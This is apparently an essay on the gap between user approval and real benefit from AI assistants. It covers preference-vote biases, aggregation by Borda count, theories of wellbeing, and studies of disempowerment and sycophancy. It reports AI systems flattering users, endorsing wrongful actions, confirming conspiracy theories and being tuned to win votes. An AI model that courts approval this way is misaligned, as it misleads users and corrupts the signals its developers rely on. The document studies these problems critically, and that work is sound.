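People who compare the same two answers twice don't always prefer the same one. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose between two personalised answers and later judged some of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. When ChatGPT shows two replies and asks which is better, the platform can't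 easily check whether the user would choose the same one again. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that users have no incentive to judge carefully, and that a company can't plant test questions among users' own queries or require them to answer twice.

### Borrowed raters, long answers and bold type

Paid raters avoid the bias that comes from which users choose to click, because the developer decides what they rate. But they have to guess what the user would think, and their guesses are unreliable. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people recruited online compared pairs of conversations and judged which system the user would have found more satisfying. Two annotators judged each pair, with "about the same" as a third option, and they agreed 47% of the time. Raters can also reward an answer for looking thorough, since they don't have to live with the consequences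 of using it.

Length and formatting sway users as well as paid raters. The usual way to measure this is to add terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ₁·Δ₁ + γ₂·Δ₂ + …)

Each Δ is a difference in presentation, such as how much longer A is or how much more bold type it contains, and each γ is the weight voters appear to give that difference. The term r is the preference for the model after removing the effect of presentation.

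Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this to about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. With all the measured features in one model, a typical increase (one standard deviation) in bold type went with 11% higher odds of winning, in length with 8%, and in vocabulary variety with 17%. These effects are small on any single vote. Between two evenly matched answers, 11% higher odds raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%, but a model that formats heavily gets that advantage in every comparison. After the adjustment, 36 of 116 models moved ten or more places in the ranking, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48.

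Tone also affects votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by LMArena (now Arena), which came to run Chatbot Arena, reports a coefficient of 0.24 for length and 0.03 for headings. When the analysts dropped the formatting features and kept only emoji and tone, a positive tone still won votes, and voters penalised neutral and negative answers. Those votes would do little to help the writer who asked for blunt criticism.

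Developers have an obvious reason to exploit these tastes. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on the site. The entry was a version customised to optimise for human preference, according to an LMArena statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The Decoder reported that it dropped to fifth once the ranking adjusted for style.

It would be a mistake to treat the adjusted ranking as the true one, since some answers are longer because they include the step the user needed. Arena acknowledges that its adjustment can't separate these answers from padded ones, because answer lengths weren't assigned at random. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no sign that the adjustment made the rankings a better measure of ability. They recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

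Citations offer a cleaner test, because a reader can check whether a citation supports the claim beside it. In *Search Arena* (2025), a comparison of models that search the web, users rewarded irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) almost as much as supporting ones (0.29), which is hard to defend as a preference for quality. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers who compared answers about the scientific literature preferred citations that supported the text. They also favored longer answers less strongly, with a length coefficient of 0.14 compared with 0.33 in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a re-analysis of the SciArena platform, found that its human judges liked more varied citations but slightly disliked having more of them.

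Rating tasks can be designed to reduce raters' preference for longer replies. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators judged short role-playing replies against detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. They chose the longer reply only 51% of the time. This may be largely because the replies were short, which left little room for padding. Requiring reasons is also practical only with paid annotators.

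### Behaviour and surveys

*UXBench* (2026) found only 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 conversations, but 10,337 cases of a user repeating a request and 4,773 of a user rephrasing one. Behaviour therefore reveals far more complaints than buttons do, but it is much worse at recording satisfaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, because people who have what they need often just leave.

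The OpenHands data show that the number of messages a user sends is an ambiguous sign of approval. In a sample of sessions with low ratings, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues saw users send repeated messages while the agent failed to recover from an error. In those sessions, a high message count was a sign of trouble. But users also rated the agent lower when it ran on GPT-5 than when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, even though they sent 32% fewer messages with GPT-5. The researchers interpreted the drop as people abandoning the task. Both readings are plausible, but message counts alone can't show which one applies.

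Returning to a product is a similarly ambiguous sign of approval. A user may come back because the assistant is useful, because opening it has become a habit, or because she no longer trusts herself to write an email without it. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that 62.3% of users returned to the tool after a report that a language model judged to be of high quality, and 54.7% returned after a low-quality one, so returning was only loosely linked to quality.

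A developer can use a survey to ask what it wants to know, but the answers depend on the wording and timing of the questions. "Was this reply helpful?" and "Would you want replies like this in future?" would probably get different answers from the writer on the day she was stung. OpenHands asks for a star rating right after a piece of work, so that users know what they are rating. At that point the user can see that the code runs, but not that a colleague will be unable to maintain it. A survey three months later could reveal this problem, but by then users may have forgotten the exchange, and those who left the product may never see the question.

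Surveys also have the selection problem, and the same formula applies, whenever satisfied and dissatisfied people answer at different rates. A 30% response rate is better than 0.1% only if the 70% who didn't answer resemble those who did. People also use rating scales differently. One user may give four stars to anything adequate while another saves four for work she admires, so the average depends partly on which of them replied.

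### Reading satisfaction from transcripts

When users don't say whether they were satisfied, a language model might be able to estimate their satisfaction from the conversation. These estimates look excellent or poor depending on whose opinion they are compared with.

Language models judge user satisfaction much as other outside readers do, but neither of the comparisons below involved asking a user. The language models tested in *GAUGE* had a correlation of 0.83 with the annotators' satisfaction ratings, almost as high as the 0.85 between annotators. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), researchers reviewed a model's satisfaction scores by hand and agreed with more than 87% of them.

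The agreement largely disappears when researchers have the users' own ratings. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which 90 Chinese speakers planned trips, recipes, gifts or courses of study and scored each of the assistant's turns from 1 to 5. Scores from language models that saw only the conversation correlated with the users' scores at 0.13 to 0.21, which accounts for at most about 4% of the variation. On OpenHands, the correlations for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 were 0.14 to 0.23. These models gave lower ratings than the users did, and o3 rarely gave five stars.

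When Wang and colleagues gave the model a summary of how the same person had rated earlier conversations on other topics, including what distinguished their ratings of three from their ratings of four, the correlation rose to 0.36. A stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users, which still leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

Breaking the question into parts can also help. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a model asked directly how satisfied the user was had a larger error than always guessing the average. When researchers asked it eight narrower questions and calibrated its answers to each human judge, the error fell to about half that of guessing the average. More examples in the prompt don't seem to be enough. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tried prompts with zero to six examples, and none made the judgements reliable.

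Most of these judges were small models or ones that newer systems have since overtaken, so the correlations may rise. But no reader could close part of the gap, because the reason for a rating is often not in the text. For example, a user may mark a travel plan down because her sister has already been to the hotel. Written complaints do provide information about the users who make them, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports mixed results from training on them. Models improved on short questions written for a test but not on longer, more complex ones.

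### How averaging hides a minority

Even with honest, stable comparisons from a perfectly random sample of users, a developer would still have to merge them into a single score for each reply. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what that merging does when people differ in ways that are missing from the preference model's input. The paper's term for these differences is *hidden context*, which covers who the rater is, the rater's mood, the day of the week and the criterion the rater happened to apply.

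Their main result is that a preference model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks replies by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. A reply's Borda count is its average probability of beating each of the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random and a preference model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

In a hypothetical example, a hundred users ask what to take for a sore back. Ten of them take blood thinners, which make ibuprofen dangerous, but none of the ten mentions it. The numbers for each group measure how much good or harm the reply does.

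| Reply | 90 users | 10 users on blood thinners | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommends ibuprofen, with a dose | 3 | −50 | −2.3 | 0.90 |
| B: asks about other medicines first | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| C: only says to see a doctor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ninety find the extra question in B a slight nuisance, so they rank A above B and B above C. The ten know they mustn't take ibuprofen, so they put A last. A therefore beats each of the other replies 90% of the time. B beats C every time but beats A only 10% of the time, for an average win rate of 55%. The preference model scores A highest, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant toward the reply that does the most harm.

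If ibuprofen merely upset the ten users' stomachs, the −50 would become −1, the average value of A would be 2.6, and A really would be the best reply. The comparisons would be identical to those in the last vote, because nobody's ranking would change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that in some cases no method can recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison records which reply someone prefers and not by how much.

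The Borda count does take the size of the minority into account. If a share x of users rank the replies A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, then A's Borda count is x and B's is 1 − x/2, so A comes first only if x is above two-thirds. If 60% of users preferred A, it would still lose to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failing of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. Without C, A would need only a simple majority. The winner can therefore depend on which other replies the developer compared, including ones it would never use.

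The Borda count has some advantages. When the hidden differences act like the same kind of random noise on every reply, it ranks replies in the same order as their average value. It also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous, since a developer that maximised average value could end up following whoever claims to care most.

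They propose training the preference model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one number, so that a wide range marks a reply people disagree about. In a test on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without any prior information about it. With ordinary training, the preference model favoured a harmful answer to 25% of manipulative prompts. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its range cut this to 13%, with little loss of accuracy in rating helpfulness. In the back-pain case, such a model might flag A as contested, but it still couldn't distinguish a bleeding risk from an upset stomach.

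### What more data can fix

Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not bias. The hypothetical assistant with 60 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down has a measured approval rate of 27%, give or take about 6 points, while its true rate is 60%. With a hundred times as many ratings, the margin would fall to 0.6 points, but the estimate would still be centred on 27%.

The inconsistency of individual comparisons is partly random, and averaging over many raters reduces that part. Unrated conversations can also help a little. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings, applied it to unrated sessions and used the rated ones to correct its errors. They report margins of error nearly 40% narrower than in an ordinary A/B test. That is hard to reconcile with the predictor's correlation of 0.29 with real ratings, which by the standard formula should narrow a margin by only about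 4%. The discrepancy may have arisen because the predictor was trained on some of the same ratings it was then used to supplement. The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, so it doesn't remove selection bias.

Correcting the other errors requires a different kind of data. For selection, a developer can pick exchanges at random and pay those users to answer a survey, so that nearly all of them do. If 60% are satisfied, the developer can combine that figure with the thumbs ratings to calculate that a is 1% and b is 4%. It can then use these rates to correct the thumbs ratings, but it has to repeat the survey often enough to notice when the rates change.

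Correcting for changing standards requires a fixed point of comparison. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each month's change in harshness from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Measuring the effect of style requires varying the formatting at random while keeping the content the same, a kind of experiment that Arena has said it hopes to run. Measuring the severity of harm requires asking people how much a reply matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical ratings recovers the average value if the numbers mean the same thing to everyone, but Wang and colleagues' user data suggest that they don't.

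Immediate ratings can't capture what users find out later, however many are collected, and an assistant trained on ratings may learn to influence the people who give them. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, its A/B tests suggested that users liked the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' signals and later called that the wrong decision, explaining that the tests had lacked the right signals to show the problem. Testing more people would have given a more precise estimate of how much users liked the model, but it would not have added the missing signals.

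## What "good for the user over time" could mean

To measure whether an assistant is good for its users, a developer has to decide what "good for" means, and philosophers have disagreed about that since antiquity. They use *wellbeing* to mean how well a person's life is going for that person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, wellbeing is separate from how morally good the person is and covers more than health.

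Most philosophers sort theories of wellbeing into three kinds, as Derek Parfit did in 1984. In his wording, quoted in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, what is best for someone is what "would make his life happiest" under the first kind, and what would best fulfil his desires throughout his life under the second. Under the third, several things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better and don't reduce to pleasure or getting what one wants.

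The user who keeps asking for reassurance, about someone who answers late and cancels dinners, shows how much depends on the choice of theory.

### Pleasant experience

*Hedonism* is the view that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, one of its best-known defenders, held that the value of an experience depends mainly on how long it lasts and how intense it is.

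A hedonist adds up how the user feels over their whole life, and so may not want the assistant to comfort the user every week. Each comforting reply brings only an evening's relief, and the eventual disappointment may be worse after two more months of hope. If candour causes one bad weekend and prevents two months of fretting, a hedonist would say the assistant should be candid.

Deception is a harder case if the user would never find out. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people whatever experiences they most value, such as writing a great novel, while they believe the experiences are real. He thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. An assistant that kept a user happily deceived for decades would be a crude version of this machine, and it seems a hedonist would have to approve of it.

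Hedonists can reply that our dislike of the machine is a useful habit and not evidence against their theory. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people absorbed in a book or a game, so we are better off believing that such activities matter for their own sake. This explains the dislike but gives no new reason to accept hedonism, so the argument remains unresolved. That matters less to a developer. Even a hedonist developer would have good reason to train for honesty, because a developer sets one policy for millions of users and can't tell which comforting illusions will last.

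### Satisfied desires

On a *desire theory*, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The experience machine isn't a problem for this theory, because someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get that by hallucinating that they wrote one. Similarly, a user who wants someone to be interested in them doesn't get that from a message saying "they're probably just busy".

The simplest version of the theory counts only present desires, and the user wants comfort right now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this version with the case of an angry boy who points a gun at his own head to get back at his mother for not letting him go to a nightclub. He would be better off putting the gun down, whatever he wants at that moment.

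Adding up satisfied desires over a whole lifetime doesn't work either. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning. If satisfied desires simply add up, the addict gains something each day. Weekly reassurance is similar, since each reply may help create the desire that the next one satisfies.

Desire theorists therefore prioritize desires about one's life as a whole, and some count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. The user probably doesn't want to be someone who asks a chatbot every week whether they are loved. An assistant working from this theory would ask what the user hopes will happen and explain what the late replies and cancellations suggest.

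This helps with Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who craves milk. On a desire theory, clear fluids are good for him because he already wants to feel better. That a better-informed Lonnie would want them is not enough by itself, since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory has to count desires that people actually have. Unwelcome candour could likewise benefit the reassurance user by serving a desire they already have.

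The standard objection to desire theories is John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A desire theory implies that this is the best life for her, which many people find hard to believe. Some desire theorists accept the conclusion, as long as she is informed and isn't suffering from a neurosis. They would also accept that spending two years waiting is best for a user who knew the chances were slim and still wanted to do it, and they would have the assistant help.

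### A list of goods

According to *objective list theories*, several things make a life better. Knowledge and friendship are common examples, and some philosophers add autonomy, in the sense of living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. By this standard, unfounded comfort is bad for the user in one way even before it causes any pain, because they understand their situation less well than they could. The assistant would help them see it accurately and perhaps suggest talking to a friend. If autonomy is on the list, the assistant would also leave the decision to them.

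Critics call these theories élitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it. One reply is to adopt a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit only people who want or enjoy them. Another is to accept the charge and point out that a theory can be both élitist and true. The hybrid theory is more useful to a developer, who can check whether the user is glad to have seen the pattern once the assistant has described it. Neither reply justifies imposing the listed goods. Whether a developer may act on a theory of wellbeing is a separate question, because a person can accept an élitist theory and still oppose all paternalism.

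All three theories imply that, by the tenth week, the assistant should mention the cancelled dinners. Their implications differ mainly in rarer cases, such as when a user never discovers that their belief is false, or knows the facts and still wants to keep waiting. A developer can therefore decide many cases without settling which theory is right.

### Two working definitions for AI

Anderson and colleagues avoid choosing between the theories. They define wellbeing as how much an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer term. They also stress that wellbeing can include discomfort, as when an athlete in pain takes pride in a personal record. Few people would reject this definition, but it is too broad for a developer to work out from it what to measure.

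Denton and colleagues divide wellbeing into four facets and describe what people gain quickly from AI and what they may lose over time in each.

| Facet | Possible gains now | Possible losses over months or years |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity (reflection, creativity, learning, critical thinking) | Less mental effort, faster work, help with new ideas | Weaker recall and judgement, skills never learned |
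| Social health (relationships, belonging, social functioning) | Advice, company, practice for difficult conversations | Less practice at compromise, less patience with people, withdrawal |
| Emotional wellbeing (emotional states and how life feels) | Comfort, relief from distress | Emotional dependence, less resilience |
| Identity and agency (self-worth, sense of control, meaning and purpose) | Confidence, freedom to explore who one is | Less trust in one's own judgement, less sense of owning one's work |

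The support for these losses comes from a review of other people's research and ranges from year-long observation to informed speculation. The losses are also not inevitable. For example, rehearsing a difficult conversation with an assistant can make someone more confident in the real one. The four facets work much like an objective list that includes pleasant feelings as one item. Denton and colleagues don't weight the facets, so a developer still has to decide what to do about an assistant that comforts people but makes them less patient with their friends.

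*Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, uses a narrower definition. A person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their values, or their actions are out of line with those values. "Values" here means the deep principles that guide someone across many situations, and each person has to discover their own.

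The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might leave their beliefs about the land alone but pressure them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should come before the environment. Or the person might understand the facts and care about the forest but, short of time, ask the assistant to write their public comment, which then misstates their position. An assistant could do the same in the opposite direction to someone who would otherwise have supported the development.

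Pressure on values is the hardest of these to identify because a good argument can also change someone's mind, and the two can look much the same in a transcript. One possible test is whether the person would still endorse the new view after learning how the assistant brought it about, but using this test would require asking them.

Transcripts rarely reveal what a person deeply values, so the researchers mostly looked for the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who could easily disempower her patient because she controls access to medicines and shapes what he understands about his illness. Whether she does depends on whether she acts in what he considers his best interest.

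### Where the two definitions disagree

Most people who can navigate by GPS don't know how to navigate by the stars. *Who's in Charge?* describes this as a loss of skill but not of empowerment, because people still know where they are and still go where they want. Losing a skill counts as disempowering only when the person needs it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on their values.

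Denton and colleagues treat the loss of skills as a harm to cognitive capacity because people need expertise to check an AI's work. A professional who stops practising may lose the ability to notice its mistakes. The narrower definition would count that too, since someone who can't spot errors will end up believing some of them. The two definitions still differ about a sailor who relies on a GPS that has never failed. His beliefs about his position are accurate, so he isn't disempowered today under the narrower definition, but he would be lost if the battery went flat. A definition based on outcomes doesn't capture this fragility until something goes wrong.

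Willing deference is another hard case. Suppose a woman is content to ask an assistant every evening what to write to her sister, and the messages always express what she means. Nothing is wrong by the definition in *Who's in Charge?*. The paper notes that children appropriately defer to their parents and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. Its test is whether the deference leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that conflict with the person's values. Denton and colleagues would worry that she is losing practice at a relationship she cares about, and perhaps trust in her own judgement. If the sisters' friendship is one of her deepest values, the two views differ less, because she will eventually need to talk to her sister without help.

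Comfort in grief separates the two definitions in a different way. A widower asks whether his wife would have lived if he had called the ambulance an hour earlier, and the truthful answer is "possibly". Under the narrower definition, telling him that he could have done nothing counts against the assistant, however kind the lie, because it gives him a false belief. Truthful comfort, such as saying that he acted on what he knew at the time, does not. Under the four facets, a developer would weigh his relief against other effects, including whether he comes to rely on the assistant instead of people who also miss her. Denton and colleagues worry that private comfort from AI could weaken how communities mourn together, a harm that no measure of the widower's own state would show.

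The definitions also differ in what they cover. In another example from *Who's in Charge?*, someone who values deep friendships reads people well and keeps making an effort, but the people around her have other priorities or live too far away. She isn't disempowered, but she may well be lonely. A developer that measured only disempowerment would have no reason to help her.

### Questionnaires about life as a whole

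In 1985, Diener, Emmons and colleagues published the Satisfaction with Life Scale, one of the questionnaires social scientists use most widely to measure wellbeing. People answer its five items on a seven-point scale. According to *Satisfaction with Life Scale (SWLS)*, it measures people's judgements about their lives, not their feelings. It therefore fits a desire theory better than it fits hedonism. It also leaves out loneliness, so a developer worried about social health would need another measure.

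The main weakness of such a judgement is that people adapt. Anderson and colleagues point out that people get used to improvements, so an early gain in wellbeing may fade. People may also get used to losses. A user whose friendships have weakened over a year of talking to an assistant might come to expect less of friends and give the same score as before.

Scores are hard to compare across cultures because equally satisfied people in two countries may choose different numbers or understand the items differently. *Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the scale works the same way across 65 nations and 40 languages. A developer can avoid part of the problem by comparing each user's answers only with that user's earlier ones.

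*The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being* reviews research that found passing moods usually have minimal effects on people's answers about their lives. In a well-known earlier experiment, from 1983, these answers differed between sunny and rainy days.

The PERMA Profiler is closer to an objective list. It has three questions each on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. One is "In general, how often do you feel joyful?", which people answer from 0 (never) to 10 (always). *The Importance of Well-Being on Resiliency of Filipino Adults* describes the full version as having 23 questions. Only one of them is about loneliness.

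Ryan, Curtis and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric properties of the PERMA Profiler for measuring wellbeing in Australian adults*, gave the fifteen core questions to 439 people who had joined an exercise trial. The overall score was consistent, meaning that people who answered one question positively tended to answer the others positively. But the answers didn't separate into the five intended parts. Scores for positive emotion and meaning correlated at 0.81, so a developer could hardly claim to have raised one without the other. A later French study, *PERMA-Profiler as a multidimensional measure of well-being in a French context*, also found that the parts overlap heavily with one another, and somewhat with symptoms of depression.

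Ryan and colleagues also found almost no relation between wellbeing scores and how much people moved or slept, as recorded by a wrist device. They treat this as evidence against the questionnaire, but it is weak evidence either way, because more sleep isn't always better and people's own reports of exercise also barely matched the device.

The questionnaire is better suited to comparing two versions of an assistant than to judging how one user is doing, because individual scores are noisy. In the original validation work, which Ryan and colleagues summarise, the same people's scores on two occasions had an average correlation of 0.78. If the changes between occasions were all noise, the spread of scores in the Australian sample implies that about a third of people's scores would change by a point or more with no change in their wellbeing. Across a thousand users, however, the average change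 would be uncertain by only about 0.06 points.

### More specific measures

Loneliness scales use several questions about feeling isolated or lacking company, which makes them more precise than a single question. But a user may feel less lonely because the assistant keeps them company, even as they see fewer people. A developer would also need to ask how much time users spend with other people.

*Who's in Charge?* rates dependence on a four-level scale, from users who treat the assistant as one tool among many and manage normally without it to users who can't function without it. A language model assigned the levels from transcripts, and across the study's scales more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. The scale also doesn't measure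 whether dependence is bad for someone. A blind user who relies on an assistant to read her mail might score high and be much better off for it.

Skill tests don't rely on self-report. A developer could have students write a program without help after a term of using the assistant, and compare them with students who had worked without the assistant. This would show whether they had learned anything, but not whether the skill still matters, since some skills, such as navigating by the stars, matter less than they once did.

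Regret reflects the person's own values more closely. *Who's in Charge?* looked for remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". But many people who regret following advice never return to say so, and people who still believe something false don't yet regret it.

Measuring progress towards the person's own goals, which Anderson and colleagues also recommend, suits users who want different things from life. But giving up a goal is sometimes the best outcome. If the reassurance user's goal is to be with this particular person, the measure would count sensibly moving on as a failure.

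Changes in any of these measures are hard to attribute to the assistant, because people also change jobs, fall ill and make friends while they are using it. Randomly assigning people to different versions solves this in principle, but one product probably has only a small effect on a person's whole life, which takes a large trial to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, a trial needs about 1,570 people in each group. For half that difference, it needs four times as many.

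Privacy limits the data further. Asking people about their loneliness or regrets months later means keeping their answers linked to their conversations. Anderson and colleagues want such follow-ups to be optional and to collect as little as possible. That protects users, but making the follow-ups optional brings back the selection bias that affects ratings.

### How the time horizon can reverse a verdict

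A developer also has to decide when to measure. Suppose the other person isn't interested. With comforting replies, the user's mood is one point above its usual level for eight weeks. Then the user learns the truth, and it is two points below for twelve weeks. With candid replies, it is two points below for four weeks and then returns to normal. In this invented example, comforting replies look better than candid ones at eight weeks but worse at twenty.

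| Week | Mood that week: comfort | Mood that week: candour | Total so far: comfort | Total so far: candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | −2 | +4 | −8 |
| 12 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 26 | 0 | 0 | −16 | −8 |

In a survey in week 4, comfort looks better than candour. In week 12, candour looks better by the user's current mood, but comfort still looks better by the total. By week 26, a survey of current mood shows no difference, although comfort has done the user twice as much harm overall.

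The order of a user's good and bad weeks may matter as well as their total wellbeing. Some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even when both contain the same amount of wellbeing.

Waiting longer can make the scores less useful to the developer, because more unrelated events affect them and more people stop answering. The right wait also depends on the request. A few hours may be enough to judge a bug fix, while it may take a term to judge a programming course and several months to judge advice about a relationship.

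The assistant has to answer before it knows any of this. If the other person is interested, comfort leaves the user at +8 and candour at −8, assuming things go equally well afterwards. Candour then leaves the user 16 points worse off than comfort would, compared with 8 points better off if the other person isn't interested. On these numbers, candour is the better choice only if the chance that the other person isn't interested is above two-thirds. One late reply comes nowhere near justifying that estimate, but ten weeks of late replies and cancelled dinners might.

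## What studies find when they observe both approval and outcomes

To find out whether approval and benefit diverge, researchers need to know both what people thought of an assistant and how those people fared afterwards. Few studies measure both. Developers have records of millions of conversations but rarely learn what the users did next. Experiments can follow people for weeks, but usually with a few thousand participants and a single model.

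### How users rate conversations that could mislead them

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* analysed the largest set of conversations, 1.5 million from one week on Claude.ai in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three counts. For reality distortion, letting a wrong statistic pass is mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. In tests, the initial filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, so the published rates are probably a little low.

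Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and below 1% of those about software development, which accounted for some 40% of all conversations.

The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems were more likely to have a thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. The pattern was the same across subject areas.

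This doesn't show that users like what harms them, because a user may be right to be pleased with a flagged conversation, such as one in which they asked for help wording a difficult message to an ex and got a good one. Stronger evidence comes from conversations in which the user appears to have been misled or to have done something they regretted. In the December sample, about 720 conversations contained signs that the user had come to believe something false, and about 270 contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had ended relationships over conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. Others had sent a message that Claude had drafted and wrote back that "it wasn't me".

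In the rated conversations, users who had adopted a false belief gave more thumbs-up than average, while those who had acted against their own values gave far fewer. Ratings seem to reflect harm only once the user can see it.

Part of this result is built into the method, though. The signs used to identify false beliefs included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and the signs of distorted actions often included regret. Grateful people tend to click thumbs-up and regretful people thumbs-down, regardless of whether the belief was false or the action distorted. The result still supports the more modest conclusion that people misled by an assistant can be sincerely grateful to it, and that their thumbs-up are counted the same as anyone else's.

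*Who's in Charge?* names two further limits. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show which reply the user liked. These users also didn't see an alternative reply, which they might have preferred.

Selection in who rates could also produce the pattern. The hypothetical assistant that satisfied 60% of users had a measured approval rate of 27% because dissatisfied users were four times as likely to rate as satisfied users. If dissatisfied users were only twice as likely to rate flagged conversations, perhaps because these were more personal, the measured approval rate for those conversations would be 43%, even though their users were no more satisfied.

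The researchers also tested whether a preference model would reward disempowering answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations ending in a message that invites such an answer, such as a request to confirm a dubious claim, and kept the 360 that most reliably produced one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each conversation. From varying numbers of these answers, the researchers selected the one that the preference model scored highest. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, they should be selected more often as the number of candidates grows.

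The share of disempowering answers barely changed in either direction. This preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it didn't simply reproduce what thumbs-up ratings seem to reward, but it didn't steer the assistant away from disempowering answers either. The test was limited by artificial prompts and inconsistent labelling. The model that labelled the answers sometimes gave different labels to two answers with the same advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

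### Flattery after a quarrel

Experiments can supply the alternative reply that the Claude data lack. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measures how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorse a user's actions. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

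On general advice questions, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The article's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of these three results, which would mean 49 percentage points.

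The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either backed them or disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either affirmed their actions or didn't.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming model were more convinced that they had been right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back with a similar question. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined quarrels. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disagreement apologised or admitted fault,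 compared with 50% of those who had received support.

In one experiment, labelling a flattering reply as AI-written didn't protect people from its influence. Participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted the writer more than those who believed an AI had, but the flattery shifted both groups' judgement about equally. A warmer or more neutral tone made no clear difference to their judgement either.

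Because the experiments assigned replies at random, they are strong evidence that the same answer can raise ratings and make people less willing to repair a quarrel. It is less certain that this leaves people worse off. In the imagined quarrels, the Reddit community had already judged who was in the wrong. In the live chats, the researchers heard only the participant's side and had deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint), so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately after the exchange, which may not match what they later did.

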